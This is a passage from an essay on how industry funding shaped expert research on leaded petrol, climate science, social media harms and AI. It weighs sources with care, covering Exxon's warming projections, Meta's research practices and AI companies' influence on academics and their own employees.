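By then leaded petrol had almost gone from American roads. In the early 1970s, when use peaked, the United States put more than 270,000 tons of lead a year into petrol. Health research was only one reason for the phase-out, which began that decade. Lead also ruins the catalytic converters that carmakers were fitting to meet other pollution rules. The full American ban for road vehicles came in 1996. Caltech's *Getting the Lead Out* dates the ban to 1986, but the rules that year still allowed a small amount of lead. The average lead level in American children's blood fell from 15 micrograms per decilitre in 1978 to 3.6 in the late 1990s. Most of the European Union stopped selling leaded petrol for cars from 2000. Algeria, the last country to do so, stopped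 in July 2021.

### Why so many experts shared one mistake

A poll of lead specialists in 1960 would probably have found broad agreement that ordinary exposure was safe. But if fifty specialists had all learned what was normal from Kehoe's measurements, their agreement would have been little better evidence than Kehoe's word. An outsider can learn something from the number of experts who agree only if those experts have partly separate grounds for their view.

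Larger studies defend against selective sharing, but they wouldn't have helped here because every new measurement started from the same false baseline. The error was discovered because somebody trained in a different field, with different instruments, had his own reasons to measure lead. A company that controls the data on its own product, as social media and AI companies now largely do, can make such chance discoveries less likely.

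At first, the companies could hold a monopoly on lead research without silencing anyone, because almost no one else was paying for it. According to Needleman, industry provided virtually all the money for American lead research for about fifty years. The Public Health Service had declined to continue its own study, and Patterson wrote that universities did little basic research on how lead affects the body between 1925 and 1965.

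Historians disagree about why public health experts let this happen. Nriagu says that the organisers designed the 1925 conference to give the fuel scientific credibility, and that its outcome was decided in advance. Rosner and Markowitz describe a conference that Hamilton and other opponents first thought they had won. In their account, the committee then settled for a quick study because its members couldn't separate their science from the needs of an economy built around the car. Kovarik (2016) thinks Rosner and Markowitz overlooked the other additives that could have stopped engines from knocking. Kovarik's *Ethyl-leaded Gasoline* argues that executives lied when they said there was no alternative. If that is right, the experts were wrong to treat the choice as one between a possible danger and the future of the car.

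Patterson blamed an older habit of thought for the neglect of lead exposure in the general population. European doctors had studied lead poisoning as a disease of particular trades since the eighteenth century, so American health officials looked for it in factories. On that view, Kehoe's funding did more to preserve this neglect than to create it.

Several of these writers have stakes of their own. Rosner testifies for plaintiffs in lead lawsuits, and Patterson and Needleman were parties to the dispute they described. But Kehoe himself backed their claim that industry dominated the research, telling Muskie's committee that the makers and distributors of lead additives had paid for most of the research on lead in people's general environment and that his laboratory had carried it out.

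## Climate change: the scientists agreed and policy still stalled

The oil industry had far more money at stake in climate science than Ethyl had in lead toxicology. Climate scientists still came to agree that humans are warming the planet, while a well-funded campaign told the public that scientists disagreed with each other.

### How researchers have measured the agreement

In 1988 the United Nations set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which periodically reviews the research and states what it supports. Its successive statements, quoted by Lewandowsky and colleagues, show how the agreement formed. In 1990 the panel reported that the warming so far matched the predictions of climate models but was no larger than natural variation. It expected that detecting a human effect unequivocally would take another decade or more. In 1996 it said that the balance of evidence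 suggested "a discernible human influence". In 2001 it attributed most of the previous 50 years' warming to human activities, and by 2013 it judged humans "extremely likely" to be the dominant cause.

Opponents were active throughout. Fossil fuel companies and their allies formed the Global Climate Coalition in 1989. According to one analysis of tax records, a network of conservative think tanks took in nearly $1 billion a year, although disputing climate science was only part of their work.

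The best-known measurement of the agreement dates from 2013, when John Cook and colleagues rated the abstracts of 11,944 papers. Of those that took a position on the cause of global warming, 97 percent accepted that humans were responsible. Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021), in *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change*, applied much the same method to papers published between 2012 and 2020. They drew 3,000 at random from 88,125, discarded 282 that weren't about climate science, and rated the rest without seeing who wrote them:

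| Position on human-caused warming | Papers |
|---|---|
| Endorses it explicitly | 428 |
| Endorses it implicitly | 417 |
| Takes no position | 1,869 |
| Rejects it | 4 |

If we leave out the papers that take no position, as Cook's team did, 845 of the remaining 849, or 99.5 percent, agree that humans are changing the climate. If we count silence as agreement, the figure is 99.85 percent. Lynas and colleagues prefer to count it, because researchers who doubted that humans were changing the climate would hardly keep publishing studies of the effects without raising the question. Researchers who accept a theory often don't restate it, as with geologists and plate tectonics.

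That is a reasonable description of what researchers believe. But many of the silent papers are about effects on wildlife or farming, and their authors probably take the cause of warming on trust from other specialists. Their agreement therefore adds little independent evidence, as with the specialists on lead who all relied on Kehoe. The roughly 97 percent agreement that several studies have found among climate experts is more informative. All of these numbers measure agreement about the cause of warming, not about how bad it will be or what governments should do.

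Lynas and colleagues also searched for dissent by using a program to pick out the 1,000 papers whose wording most resembled that of known sceptical papers. They found that 28 of the 1,000 were sceptical.

### What Exxon's scientists projected

Exxon's own scientists shared the mainstream view. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) collected all 16 projections of future warming they could find in the company's internal documents and its scientists' published papers from 1977 to 2003. Exxon scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of them, usually with academic co-authors, and took the other four from outside research.

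Ten of Exxon's 16 projections, or 63 percent, were statistically consistent with the temperatures that followed. Some documents gave high, low and central versions of one projection, and if each graph or table counts only once, 10 of 12 were consistent, or 83 percent. On average, Exxon's scientists projected warming of 0.20°C per decade, compared with 0.19°C in 18 projections by academic and government scientists. Supran and colleagues also calculated a skill score, on which 100 percent is a perfect match with observations and anything below zero is worse than assuming no warming. Exxon's projections averaged 67 percent and the independent ones 69 percent.

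In public the company said something different. An internal memo from 1988 recommended emphasising the uncertainty of the science. In 2015 Rex Tillerson, then chief executive, said that nobody really knew how the climate would differ between carbon dioxide levels of 450 and 600 parts per million, because "the models simply are not that good". Exxon had projected in 1982 that the difference would be 1.3°C.

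Exxon's managers knew in 1982 what their scientists expected, although they couldn't have known how accurate the projections would be. The scientists never suggested in their reports that human-caused warming might not happen. Supran and Oreskes have both given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, but anyone can repeat their comparison using the published graphs and temperature records.

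Five of the 12 documents with projections were peer-reviewed papers. Exxon let specialists see at least some of its best work, whereas R.J. Reynolds left many of its findings on cigarette smoke unpublished. Exxon's research money therefore strengthened the expert consensus that its public statements cast doubt on.

### How the public and Congress got a different picture

In 2016 only 27 percent of American adults told the Pew Research Center that almost all scientists agreed that humans were causing climate change. In other surveys that year, just under 70 percent said that *most* scientists agreed, up from 50 percent in 2010.

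Dissenters make up about 3 percent of practising climate scientists, but institutes and trade associations made them prominent. *Weaponizing economics* (Franta, 2021) gives several examples. In 1992 William O'Keefe, a senior official of the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main trade association, wrote to The New York Times to dispute the danger of global warming. He cited "some of the country's leading scientists", who had worked through the George C. Marshall Institute and concluded that the sun was the main influence on the climate. O'Keefe later became that institute's chief executive. In 1997 he told readers of The Washington Post that the IPCC could not yet distinguish human-induced changes in climate from natural ones. The panel had reported the opposite a year earlier. Also in 1997, Senator Chuck Hagel argued for a resolution against the planned Kyoto climate treaty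 and put into the Congressional Record a newspaper article whose title denied that there was a scientific consensus.

Journalists made the dissenters seem more numerous than they were. From 1988 to 2002, more than half of the climate coverage in leading American newspapers balanced mainstream scientists against their critics. In 2011 and 2012, 17 percent of media articles on climate change still cited contrarians. Lewandowsky and colleagues describe experiments that suggest that hearing a single dissenting opinion can reduce people's confidence that the evidence is good enough to guide policy, and that telling people about the consensus makes them more likely to accept the science.

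Some dissenters depended heavily on the industry. Inside Climate News' *Willie Soon's Funding Sources and Disclosure Practices Unusual in Climate Research* reports that all of Soon's research funding since 2002 had come from fossil fuel interests, except for two grants from an observatory. Soon had also let his funders review results in advance and remain anonymous. The reporters couldn't find any mainstream climate scientist who had done the same.

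It is much harder to say how many minds the campaign changed. The language of the network of sceptical organisations and that of the mainstream media grew more alike between 1993 and 2013, but Lewandowsky and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show which influenced the other. Cook (2017) cites a review of many surveys in which party and ideology were the strongest influences on people's beliefs about climate. The campaign may have helped make climate change a partisan issue, but that is conjecture. In 2021, the Center for American Progress counted 139 members of Congress who rejected the evidence for human-caused climate change. Some of them would probably have opposed regulation whatever they thought scientists believed.

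### Did the critics' framing seep into the science?

Critics may also have affected how climate scientists worked without changing their conclusions about the cause of warming. *Seepage* (Lewandowsky, Oreskes and colleagues, 2015) argues that scientists can absorb their critics' framing of a question even while rebutting the critics' claims. Scientists may play down a risk for fear of fitting the alarmist stereotype, or may wrongly think that their colleagues take a loud minority view seriously.

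Their main example is the "pause". For about a decade from 1998, the planet warmed more slowly than average, and in 2006 a newspaper column announced that global warming had stopped. Scientists then published more than 200 papers about the slowdown, some of which treated it as a challenge to the mainstream theory. Yet at any time since 1989, anyone who looked at enough years would have found a significant warming trend. Researchers later disguised the temperature record as figures for world agricultural output and showed it to economists and statisticians, who judged that it was misleading to claim the rise had stopped.

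The 2019 model in which simulated scientists studied the real temperature record was partly a test of this idea. Each time agents see a warming trend of $\beta$ degrees per year, they multiply their odds that the climate is changing by

$$10^{\,\beta - S},$$

where $S$ is a bias, set at zero for scientists and 0.015 for contrarians. Agents do this six times a year, once after looking at the data and five times after hearing from someone else. With a steady trend of 0.018 degrees per year, a scientist who starts with a credence of 1 percent reaches 50 percent in about 18 years. A contrarian would take about 111.

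Contrarians influence the scientists by telling them about three-year trends. Suppose that the latest three-year trend is zero and that one message in five comes from a contrarian. One of the scientist's six updates that year then adds nothing, so the log of the odds rises by a sixth less than it otherwise would. The scientist's belief still moves in the same direction, but more slowly, as in the full simulations. For the years of the pause, though, Lewandowsky and colleagues found a clear effect only when contrarians supplied at least a fifth of the messages, and they call the evidence for that period mixed.

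Even this may overstate the case. The simulated scientists give a contrarian's three-year trend as much weight as a colleague's 15-year trend, whereas real climatologists know that three years is too short. The model also measures how quickly scientists become convinced and leaves out how they frame questions, which was the subject of the original claim. And scientists had good reason to study why warming had slowed, so they might have written many of the 200 papers even if no critic had mentioned a pause.

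Interviews provide more direct evidence that hostile pressure changed how scientists communicated. One researcher interviewed climate scientists who had received freedom-of-information requests, which can force them to release their private emails. All of them had changed how they communicated, many censored themselves, and a minority felt less able to express research ideas. Another study found that the IPCC's 2013 report used more cautious language than documents from a think tank that rejected the consensus. But caution is also an ordinary habit among scientists, whom Lewandowsky described as "reticent to begin with" in the Inside Climate News article *Climate Denial Takes a Toll on Scientists—and Science*. Nobody has measured how much their critics added to that reticence.

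### Economists who counted only the costs

The oil industry also hired economists. Beginning in 1991, the American Petroleum Institute repeatedly paid for studies by Charles River Associates, a consulting firm, of what climate policy would cost. Franta reconstructs the method from a 1997 report on the Kyoto treaty, since details of the models remain proprietary:

1. Project emissions without any policy. The economists expected them to grow by about 60 percent in rich countries by 2030.
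2. Set a limit, such as a return to 1990 levels by 2010.
3. Assume that people will meet the limit mainly by using less energy, and calculate how far its price must rise to make them do so.
4. Stop the price from rising once a carbon-free source becomes competitive. The economists assumed that such a source would cost six times as much as fossil fuel for ever, or four times as much if things went well.
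5. Convert the higher price into lost output and jobs.

The model produced a carbon price of $200 to $350 a ton in 2010, rising to between $430 and $580 in 2030. It left out the benefits of avoiding climate damage and breathing cleaner air. It also assumed that the economy was already performing as well as possible, so any limit on emissions was bound to have a cost.

Paul Bernstein, one of the economists, later told Franta that the Petroleum Institute knew these models "would produce the results the API wanted". Bernstein still thinks the work was a sound estimate of costs but regrets that he couldn't tell the whole story. This resembles industrial selection, because the institute could pay for a method whose results it could predict, without needing to interfere with them. A 1978 handbook for regulated industries had recommended hiring leading experts as consultants, and added that these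 experts "must not recognize that they have lost their objectivity".

Members of Congress cited the firm's figures for years, often without mentioning who paid for them. One member called the firm "independent" in 2009. Senator James Inhofe said in 2013 that, as far as he knew, nobody had challenged it, although economists working for an environmental group had published a critique in 2005.

Franta concludes that the studies played a key role in defeating climate policy. Opponents did use them, but the record can't show that votes would have gone differently without them, and the Senate rejected the first major bill to cap emissions by 55 to 43. Franta has also worked as a consulting expert in climate lawsuits.

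It is even less clear whether the money changed what economists in general believed. In a 1983 National Academy of Sciences report, the eminent economists Thomas Schelling and William Nordhaus had advised adapting to a warmer climate, and Franta presents no evidence that the industry paid them to do so. Bernstein points out that a modelling group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did similar work, but Franta notes that fossil fuel companies fund that group too. The similarity might mean that industry money had influenced several groups, or that standard economic assumptions produce high cost estimates whoever funds the work. *Is it economists' fault?*, a commentary on Franta's paper, says there are "some real biases" in the wider body of economic analysis, beyond the work of paid consultants.

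### University energy centres and their funders

In *Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers*, Almond, Du and Papp (2022) looked for a similar lean inside universities. They chose natural gas because experts dispute its place in climate policy. Gas burns more cleanly than coal but is mostly methane, a powerful greenhouse gas that leaks from wells and pipelines.

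Researchers collected more than a million sentences from reports by 26 energy centres in the United States, Britain and Canada. According to Gizmodo's *How Oil & Gas Funding Distorts Energy Research*, the reports numbered 1,706 and were published between 2009 and 2020. Three of the centres, at Columbia, MIT and Stanford, had prominent fossil fuel funders. A program called VADER scored each sentence as positive or negative, using a list of words with fixed scores. The three centres wrote more positively about gas than about renewable energy, and roughly as positively about gas as the gas industry's associations did. The other 23 centres were more positive about solar and hydropower than about gas.

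The sharpest criticism comes from Columbia. In *Response to Nature Climate Change article by Almond et al*, Bordoff and Heal (2025) point out that VADER scores the mood of a whole sentence, whatever the sentence is about. When they tested it on "We are all happy because we got rid of natural gas", it gave a strongly positive score. About a third of the 1,556 Columbia "sentences" that mentioned gas were fragments of tables, footnotes and page headers. VADER rated 68 percent of the 1,556 as positive. When Bordoff and Heal asked ChatGPT about the attitude to gas in each one, it rated 24 percent positive, 65 percent neutral and 11 percent negative.

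Bordoff directs the Columbia centre, so he has a stake in the answer, but his examples are easy to check and the tool is plainly crude. Its crudeness doesn't explain the difference between the centres, since Almond and colleagues used the same tool on all of them. Bordoff and Heal rescored only Columbia's sentences, so they can't say whether a better tool would still find a difference.

Bordoff and Heal's complaint about the comparison is harder to answer. Columbia's centre often writes about pipelines, markets and war, while many of the others concentrate on climate and sustainability. A report on Russian gas exports will discuss gas differently from a report on emissions. *Comments on Almond et al* (2025) adds that the less fossil-funded centres were more favourable to oil than the three fossil-funded ones were. This counts against the idea that centres favour whatever their funders sell,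 since most of those funders earn more from oil than from gas.

Another weakness is that some of the 23 comparison centres may have undisclosed fossil fuel money, which could have hidden part of a real effect. Even at the three well-known centres, only 23 percent of reports acknowledged their funding.

Almond and colleagues don't claim that the money caused the difference. Companies might have chosen to fund centres that already saw a future for gas. Comparing each centre's reports before and after the money arrived would help separate these explanations.

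### Why climate science held up

Unlike lead toxicology, climate science never depended on one company-funded laboratory. Almost all the money for mainstream climate research comes from government agencies, which award it through open competition and publish the results. No oil company could end a line of research by cancelling a contract, as the drug companies did to Winkle. This difference is well documented, but the idea that it was decisive is a guess based on comparing a few fields that differ in many other ways.

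There is better evidence that independent data helped. Britain's Met Office and NASA each maintain a global temperature record. The Met Office record left out much of the Arctic, which is warming faster than anywhere else, and so understated recent warming. Researchers found and filled the gap, and the two records then largely agreed. For decades, specialists on lead had no second record that could have exposed Kehoe's error.

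Climate scientists can also check thermometer readings against sea levels, glaciers and the movements of wild species, which a faulty instrument in one laboratory couldn't affect. Independent evidence also seems to have protected the simulated scientists from the contrarians.

It is less clear how much the IPCC mattered. By the early 1980s, several years before the panel existed, Exxon's scientists were making much the same projections as academics, so specialists might well have agreed without it. The panel may have mattered more to outsiders, who could compare O'Keefe's account of what climate scientists believed with its published report, though most newspaper readers presumably didn't.

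The oil companies may also never have tried very hard to change climate scientists' minds. Exxon did good research and published some of it. Persuading the public may have been cheaper than persuading scientists.

The economics of climate policy is a closer comparison to climate science than lead is, because the same industry tried to influence both during the same years. Economists had no equivalent of the temperature record. Nobody could observe what the Kyoto treaty would have cost the United States, which never ratified it, and outsiders couldn't fully inspect the consultants' models. Fossil fuel companies also helped fund the groups at MIT and Stanford that people might have asked for a second opinion.

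## Social media research: how far company ties reach in a young field

Climate scientists could check the oil industry's claims against independent temperature measurements, but social media researchers have little comparable data because the companies record what people do and see on their platforms and decide who can look at the records. The companies also fund some of the outside researchers who study them. Much of this funding appears in public records, so researchers have been able to measure how far it reaches, probably more fully than for tobacco, lead or oil.

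### Counting the ties

In January 2026, Bak-Coleman's group posted a count of company ties in prominent social media research. O'Connor (2026), a member of the group, writes in *It’s now official, tech is the new tobacco* that the count found ties in at least half of the work, many of them undisclosed.

The researchers took 295 papers from leading journals and searched openly available records for authors who had received industry funding, collaborated with a company or worked for one. They checked every tie by hand. They found ties that the authors could have disclosed in 49 percent of the papers (about 145), but a reader could have identified a tie from the paper itself in only 20 percent. That leaves roughly 86 papers with ties that a reader could not have identified from the paper.

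Only 21 percent of the authors had ties. The top tenth of authors held 79 percent of the support, which tended to come through relationships that lasted for years. Many of the editors and reviewers who judged the papers also had undisclosed ties. Including the editors and reviewers, the researchers estimated that only about one paper in five was independent of industry at every stage.

In their earlier paper, Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they don't think authors are hiding anything. They found several who reported company funding and then declared no competing interests, which suggests that these authors didn't regard the money as a conflict of interest.

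Papers with company ties got more attention from other researchers, policy makers, journalists and social media users. But the study compared only topics and attention, so it can't show that ties changed what anyone found. Barnes and Bero, by contrast, compared the conclusions of reviewers with and without tobacco ties. The study also can't show whether ties caused the extra attention. A skilled researcher may attract both company support and space in leading journals, and would probably get more attention than average even without the support.

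The 49 percent figure could mislead in either direction. Public records miss most consulting, shareholdings and unrestricted gifts, so the true share is probably higher. But some ties are slight. Jevin West, one of the researchers, declares that he was senior personnel on a $50,000 Meta grant in 2018 but received none of the money. Nobody knows whether less prominent journals have a similar share.

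### Studying users instead of products

The researchers also sorted the papers into five topics by the works they cited. Company ties were more common in research on how people share misinformation than in research on platform dynamics, which is more likely to reveal harm from the product itself. There were nearly twice as many papers on sharing misinformation, but they averaged only about half as many citations as papers on platforms, so the two topics had similar citation totals. The misinformation papers got considerably more public attention overall.

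One would expect this pattern if companies were funding distraction research. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which Facebook (now Meta) argued that users were more responsible than the algorithm for polarisation. Google, Facebook and Twitter also funded or helped with research on "nudges", such as labels that discourage people from sharing false posts. On its website, Meta tells parents that teenagers' mental health results from many factors, which is true but would still be true if Instagram were one of the more harmful ones.

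Access to data could also explain the tilt. For years, companies let outsiders download what users posted but gave them almost no way to examine how algorithms chose what to show, so even a researcher with no company money would have found it much easier to study users. The researchers who counted the ties also acknowledge that companies may have supported people who already wanted to study misinformation, which would be industrial selection.

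### Research that stays inside the company

Social media companies collect data on their users, so they can discover harms that outsiders can't. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, Meta found that "eating disorder adjacent content" made up 10.5 percent of the feeds of teenagers with body image problems, compared with 3.3 percent for other teenagers. The difference doesn't show that the posts caused the problems, since an algorithm might show such posts to teenagers who were already worried about their bodies.

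Meta is giving four university laboratories data on teenage users through the Center for Open Science, a non-profit that promotes transparent research. The laboratories are not allowed to ask for the specific content that the teenagers saw or shared, but outsiders would need to know what each teenager saw to investigate further. The laboratories' studies could be honest and still miss a harm that comes from particular kinds of post.

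Documents from a lawsuit over harm to minors show how some research never starts. *What is design bias in science, and why is Meta doing it?* (O'Connor, 2026) describes a dispute between Meta's researchers, who wanted to run a long-term study of young people with the University of Chicago, and its lawyers, who were trying to block or redesign the study. The researchers asked whether the lawyers would approve a study that included only questions about social support and positive outcomes, and whether they could follow young people over time if the study wasn't specifically about Facebook or Instagram.

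Meta disputes the wider accusation that it hid evidence of harm. It said the plaintiffs relied on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions" (Insurance Journal, *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege*, 2025). In August 2026 a senior Meta data analyst told a Tennessee jury that the company shouldn't publish its user research, because an earlier leak had shown that people would misinterpret it (Law360, *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*).

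The analyst's argument has some merit. A company that looks for harm creates evidence that others can use against it, so forced publication might lead companies to do less research. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recognise this danger. But if the research stays secret, nobody outside can tell whether the company interprets it any better than the public would.

### Access by permission

The most ambitious attempt to give outside researchers access was a set of experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election. Two academics with existing ties to Meta led the outside team. They could choose colleagues only from people who had taken part in Social Science One, an earlier data-sharing scheme with the company. Meta also had to approve every experimental design. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, called the arrangement "independence by permission".

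The first papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023. Clegg (2023), then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* that they added to evidence that key features of Meta's platforms do not "alone" cause harmful polarisation. Hendrix and Barrett (2024) write in *The Politics of Social Media Research* that the release led to headlines suggesting that concerns about Facebook were perhaps overblown. The experiments couldn't support so broad a conclusion, because they changed some users' experience for a short time, while polarisation may build up over years and reach people through friends and news that Facebook has also affected.

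Meta had also introduced 63 temporary "break glass" measures against harmful content while the experiments were running. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting air filters in a factory only while someone measures its pollution. If the measures made the ordinary feed less inflammatory, comparing it with an alternative feed would understate the usual algorithm's harm. Meta may have had good reasons to take emergency steps around a tense election, but the papers' reviewers needed to know about those steps and didn't.

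Some of the academics have defended their independence. González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, agree that companies have too much power over access to data, but strongly reject the claim that the team let Meta control how variables were coded. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* objects that academics in such collaborations rely on the platforms' own classifiers, programs that sort content or users into categories. It also objects that the original papers never explicitly mentioned the break-glass measures.

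Both sides could be right about the variables, because a team can decide independently how to analyse a category while depending on the company's software to determine what belongs in it. They are closer on the wider question of access than the exchange suggests, since people involved in the project told Times Higher Education that future collaborations shouldn't copy its model.

Drug companies sponsor many trials of their own products. Isabelle Freiling, a co-author of the article that González-Bailón and Lazer criticised, therefore went too far when she told the University of Utah that "we would never accept such conflicts of interest" in drug or tobacco research. The better comparison is with medicine's trial registries, where outsiders can at least see that a study exists. Journals that publish research on social media don't usually require studies to be registered.

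Even when a company shares data willingly, errors can go unnoticed if nobody can check the data. Members of Social Science One waited almost two years for data from Meta, then published several papers before anyone discovered that nearly half of the users with identified political preferences were missing. Nothing suggests that Meta left them out on purpose. But unlike climate scientists, these researchers had no second record that could have exposed the gap.

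Researchers who work without the companies' permission now have fewer options. Meta has closed CrowdTangle, a tool many of them relied on, and X told some to delete the data they already had or pay $42,000 a month.

### Choices that favour a finding

A company can also influence a result through the design of a study, without changing any data. When Twitter, now X, tested notes that users write to correct misleading posts, its researchers measured how much less people engaged with a post once it had a note. Suppose, hypothetically, that people would share a post 1,000 times without a note, and that 800 of those shares happen before the note appears. If the note halves the remaining 200 shares, the study reports a 50 percent reduction, but total sharing falls by only 10 percent. Both figures are accurate, but the 50 percent figure makes the notes seem much more effective.

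Bak-Coleman and colleagues also accuse Meta of applying a stricter statistical standard to harms than to benefits. In one of the 2020 experiments, votes for Donald Trump fell by 2.6 percent among people who left the platform. If leaving had no effect, a result at least that large would occur by chance about 1.5 percent of the time ($p = 0.015$). The team tested many outcomes, which makes a chance finding more likely. Correcting for this raised the figure to 0.076, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Earlier company research on Facebook's benefits for well-being used a cut-off of 0.1, which the corrected result would have passed.

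The inconsistency is real, but it is weak evidence of bias because different teams did the two studies about a decade apart, and correcting for many tests is good practice. The more lenient study, on well-being, seems the better target for criticism.

The lawsuit documents are stronger evidence of intent. O'Connor describes Meta staff comparing survey questions. They preferred asking whether Meta and parents have the same interests to asking how well Meta solves the problems on its platforms, partly because the second question presumed there were problems. They also discussed working with the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, to "greatly shape the nature of the questions they will explore", though O'Connor doesn't show that the Academies let them.

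### Critics whom nobody paid

The same documents show that Meta planned to influence researchers' opinion of the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who argues that social media has damaged young people's mental health. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reports an internal goal to "get the academic community to disavow" him. *Meta Executives Met to 'Get the Academic Community to Disavow' Jonathan Haidt* (Heer, 2026) reports that one executive hoped to get "Gellman", presumably the statistician Andrew Gelman, to write a hostile piece. Gelman says that nobody at Meta ever contacted him about Haidt.

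Other critics of Haidt then had to defend themselves. Odgers (2026), who has studied adolescent mental health for 25 years, says in *No. I was not paid to critique the Anxious Generation* that Meta does not fund that research and never tried to shape her public statements. Heer found no direct reference to Odgers in the notes. boyd (2026) says in *No one paid me to disagree with Jonathan Haidt* that many scholars who disagree with Haidt knew nothing of the plan, and that people often call researchers in this field corporate shills when their findings are politically inconvenient.

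Meta's plan may therefore have hurt Haidt's independent critics more than it hurt Haidt. Someone who knows that a company wanted to recruit critics, but not whom it recruited, has a reason to discount all of them. Odgers and boyd may be right about the evidence, and dismissing them because Meta would like their conclusions would be an example of the genetic fallacy.

O'Connor reports similar resentment among academics with company funding. Some replied to the group's papers that their friends at Meta were good people and good researchers. That doesn't rebut a count of company ties, since the heart-drug companies had funded good researchers too. These academics also objected that social media isn't harmful in the way tobacco is. This objection matters for policy, and researchers still disagree about how harmful social media is.

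### How a fifth of authors reach half of the papers

It may seem odd that 21 percent of authors could give 49 percent of papers a company tie. Simple arithmetic explains most of it, because one author is enough. If a share $p$ of researchers have ties and a paper involves $n$ of them, picked at random, the chance that at least one has a tie is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.21$, the chance that at least one of three authors has a tie is 51 percent. If an editor and three reviewers come from the same pool, the chance for all seven people is 81 percent, close to the researchers' estimate that four papers in five had at least one such tie. Ties could therefore reach this far without companies placing anyone deliberately or journals favouring people the companies fund. With five authors, the chance that at least one has a tie would be 69 percent, so if teams are typically that large, people with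 ties must often work with each other.

One author with a tie may have little say over a paper's conclusions, but a group of experts without ties is hard to find. If a government picked ten of these authors at random for an advisory panel, there would be about a 9 percent chance that none had a tie, and their papers would often not show which of them had ties.

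## AI companies and the researchers who judge AI risk

AI companies employ many of the people who know most about advanced AI, and they control most of the systems that outside researchers would need to study. The companies have a stake in avoiding regulation, and many researchers have a stake in the companies because their jobs or research depend on them.

### What researchers stand to gain

In January 2026, several prominent staff left Thinking Machines, an AI start-up. A former OpenAI researcher told Fortune (2026) that some of them were getting "insane packages" to return to OpenAI. Companies also commonly pay staff partly in shares, so an employee's savings can depend on whether regulators let the company release its next product. Academics may have future pay in mind too. A study of AI researchers at five leading institutions found that a quarter moved to industry.

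Fortune suggests computing power as another reason for the departures, because new companies lack the huge data centres that established ones have. Universities are further behind. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, counts 95 notable AI models released in 2025. Working alone, companies made 87 of them and universities made one. Developers kept the training code private for 80 of the 95, and most often released their models through an online service they run. Outsiders can question such a model on the company's terms, but they can't see how the company trained it.

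Companies produced only 11.5 percent of AI publications in 2024, compared with 68 percent for universities. Companies working alone produced 19 of the 100 most cited AI publications of 2022, but only six of the top 100 of 2024. The drop may only mean that companies are publishing less of their best work.

### Company money in academic research

In a study from December 2025, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, used the acknowledgements in papers from ten leading AI conferences to find out who had paid for the research. Companies had funded 4 percent of the papers in 2016, 11 percent in 2020 and 9 percent in 2022, when the data end. Papers with company funding attracted the most citations:

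| Funding, 2018–2022 | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 |
| Public or non-profit | 25,190 | 44 | 171 |
| None acknowledged | 19,820 | 10 | 49 |

Some of their other conclusions are weaker. Gnewuch and Ruas say that the type of funding accounts for 13.3 percent of the variation in citations, but 0.133 is the correlation. Squaring it gives the share of variation, which is under 2 percent. They also call company-funded research insular because it cites other company-funded research more than one would expect. By their own measure, though, this tendency is even stronger among publicly funded papers and among unfunded papers.

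As with social media research, the money may not have caused the extra attention. Companies also publish tools that many researchers use and cite, such as Meta's PyTorch. The count of funded papers is probably too low, because acknowledgements often leave out free computing time and access to models, and the data don't include NeurIPS, the largest AI conference. Citations don't measure researchers' views on AI risk, but they do reflect prominence, which is how industrial selection works in Holman and Bruner's model.

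In 2021, Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. They argued that both industries used this funding to look socially responsible, to influence universities' events and decisions, to steer individual scientists' questions, and to find sympathetic academics. The comparison is most convincing on the last point, since tobacco companies looked for scientists who already doubted that smoking was dangerous. The comparison doesn't show that AI companies have had similar success.

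Gnewuch and Ruas cite an earlier finding that 59 percent of papers on the ethics and social effects of AI in leading journals had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company. As in social media research, ties among only a fifth of authors could produce that figure, if each paper had four authors picked at random. Still, in a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, a majority said that the technology industry plays too big a part in setting research priorities.

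In 2026, more than 150 philosophers signed an open letter asking journals to require authors to disclose ties to AI companies. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, an essay about the letter, supports disclosure but concludes that the conflicts of interest, though real, are not significant. Most philosophical work on AI is critical, and the essay points out that philosophers have their own incentives to criticize it. Journals are more likely to accept criticism of AI than praise, grants go to people who can identify ethical problems, and chatbots have made teaching harder. On this view, a few company-funded enthusiasts would make the literature slightly less one-sided. The essay's author is enthusiastic about AI but reports taking no money from the industry.

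This argument is reasonable for the literature as a whole but less reassuring about particular questions. Philosophers could publish hundreds of papers against biased algorithms while only people paid by a company had time to write about some other risk. The essay itself acknowledges that readers can check an argument but can't see which questions its author chose to neglect.

### What companies keep from the public

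A company has more control over its own staff than over academics. From at least 2019, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Outsiders learned of this in 2024 because Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI safety there, refused to sign and told a journalist. OpenAI then said it would not enforce the terms. While the terms were in force, former employees might have stayed silent because they had no concerns or because they stood to lose a lot of money.

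There is also a dispute about what OpenAI lets its economists publish. Tom Cunningham, who left its economic research team in September 2025, described in a farewell message a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. Four anonymous sources told Wired that the company had become reluctant to publish research on AI's harm to the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* quotes the company's reply that it had only expanded the team's scope.

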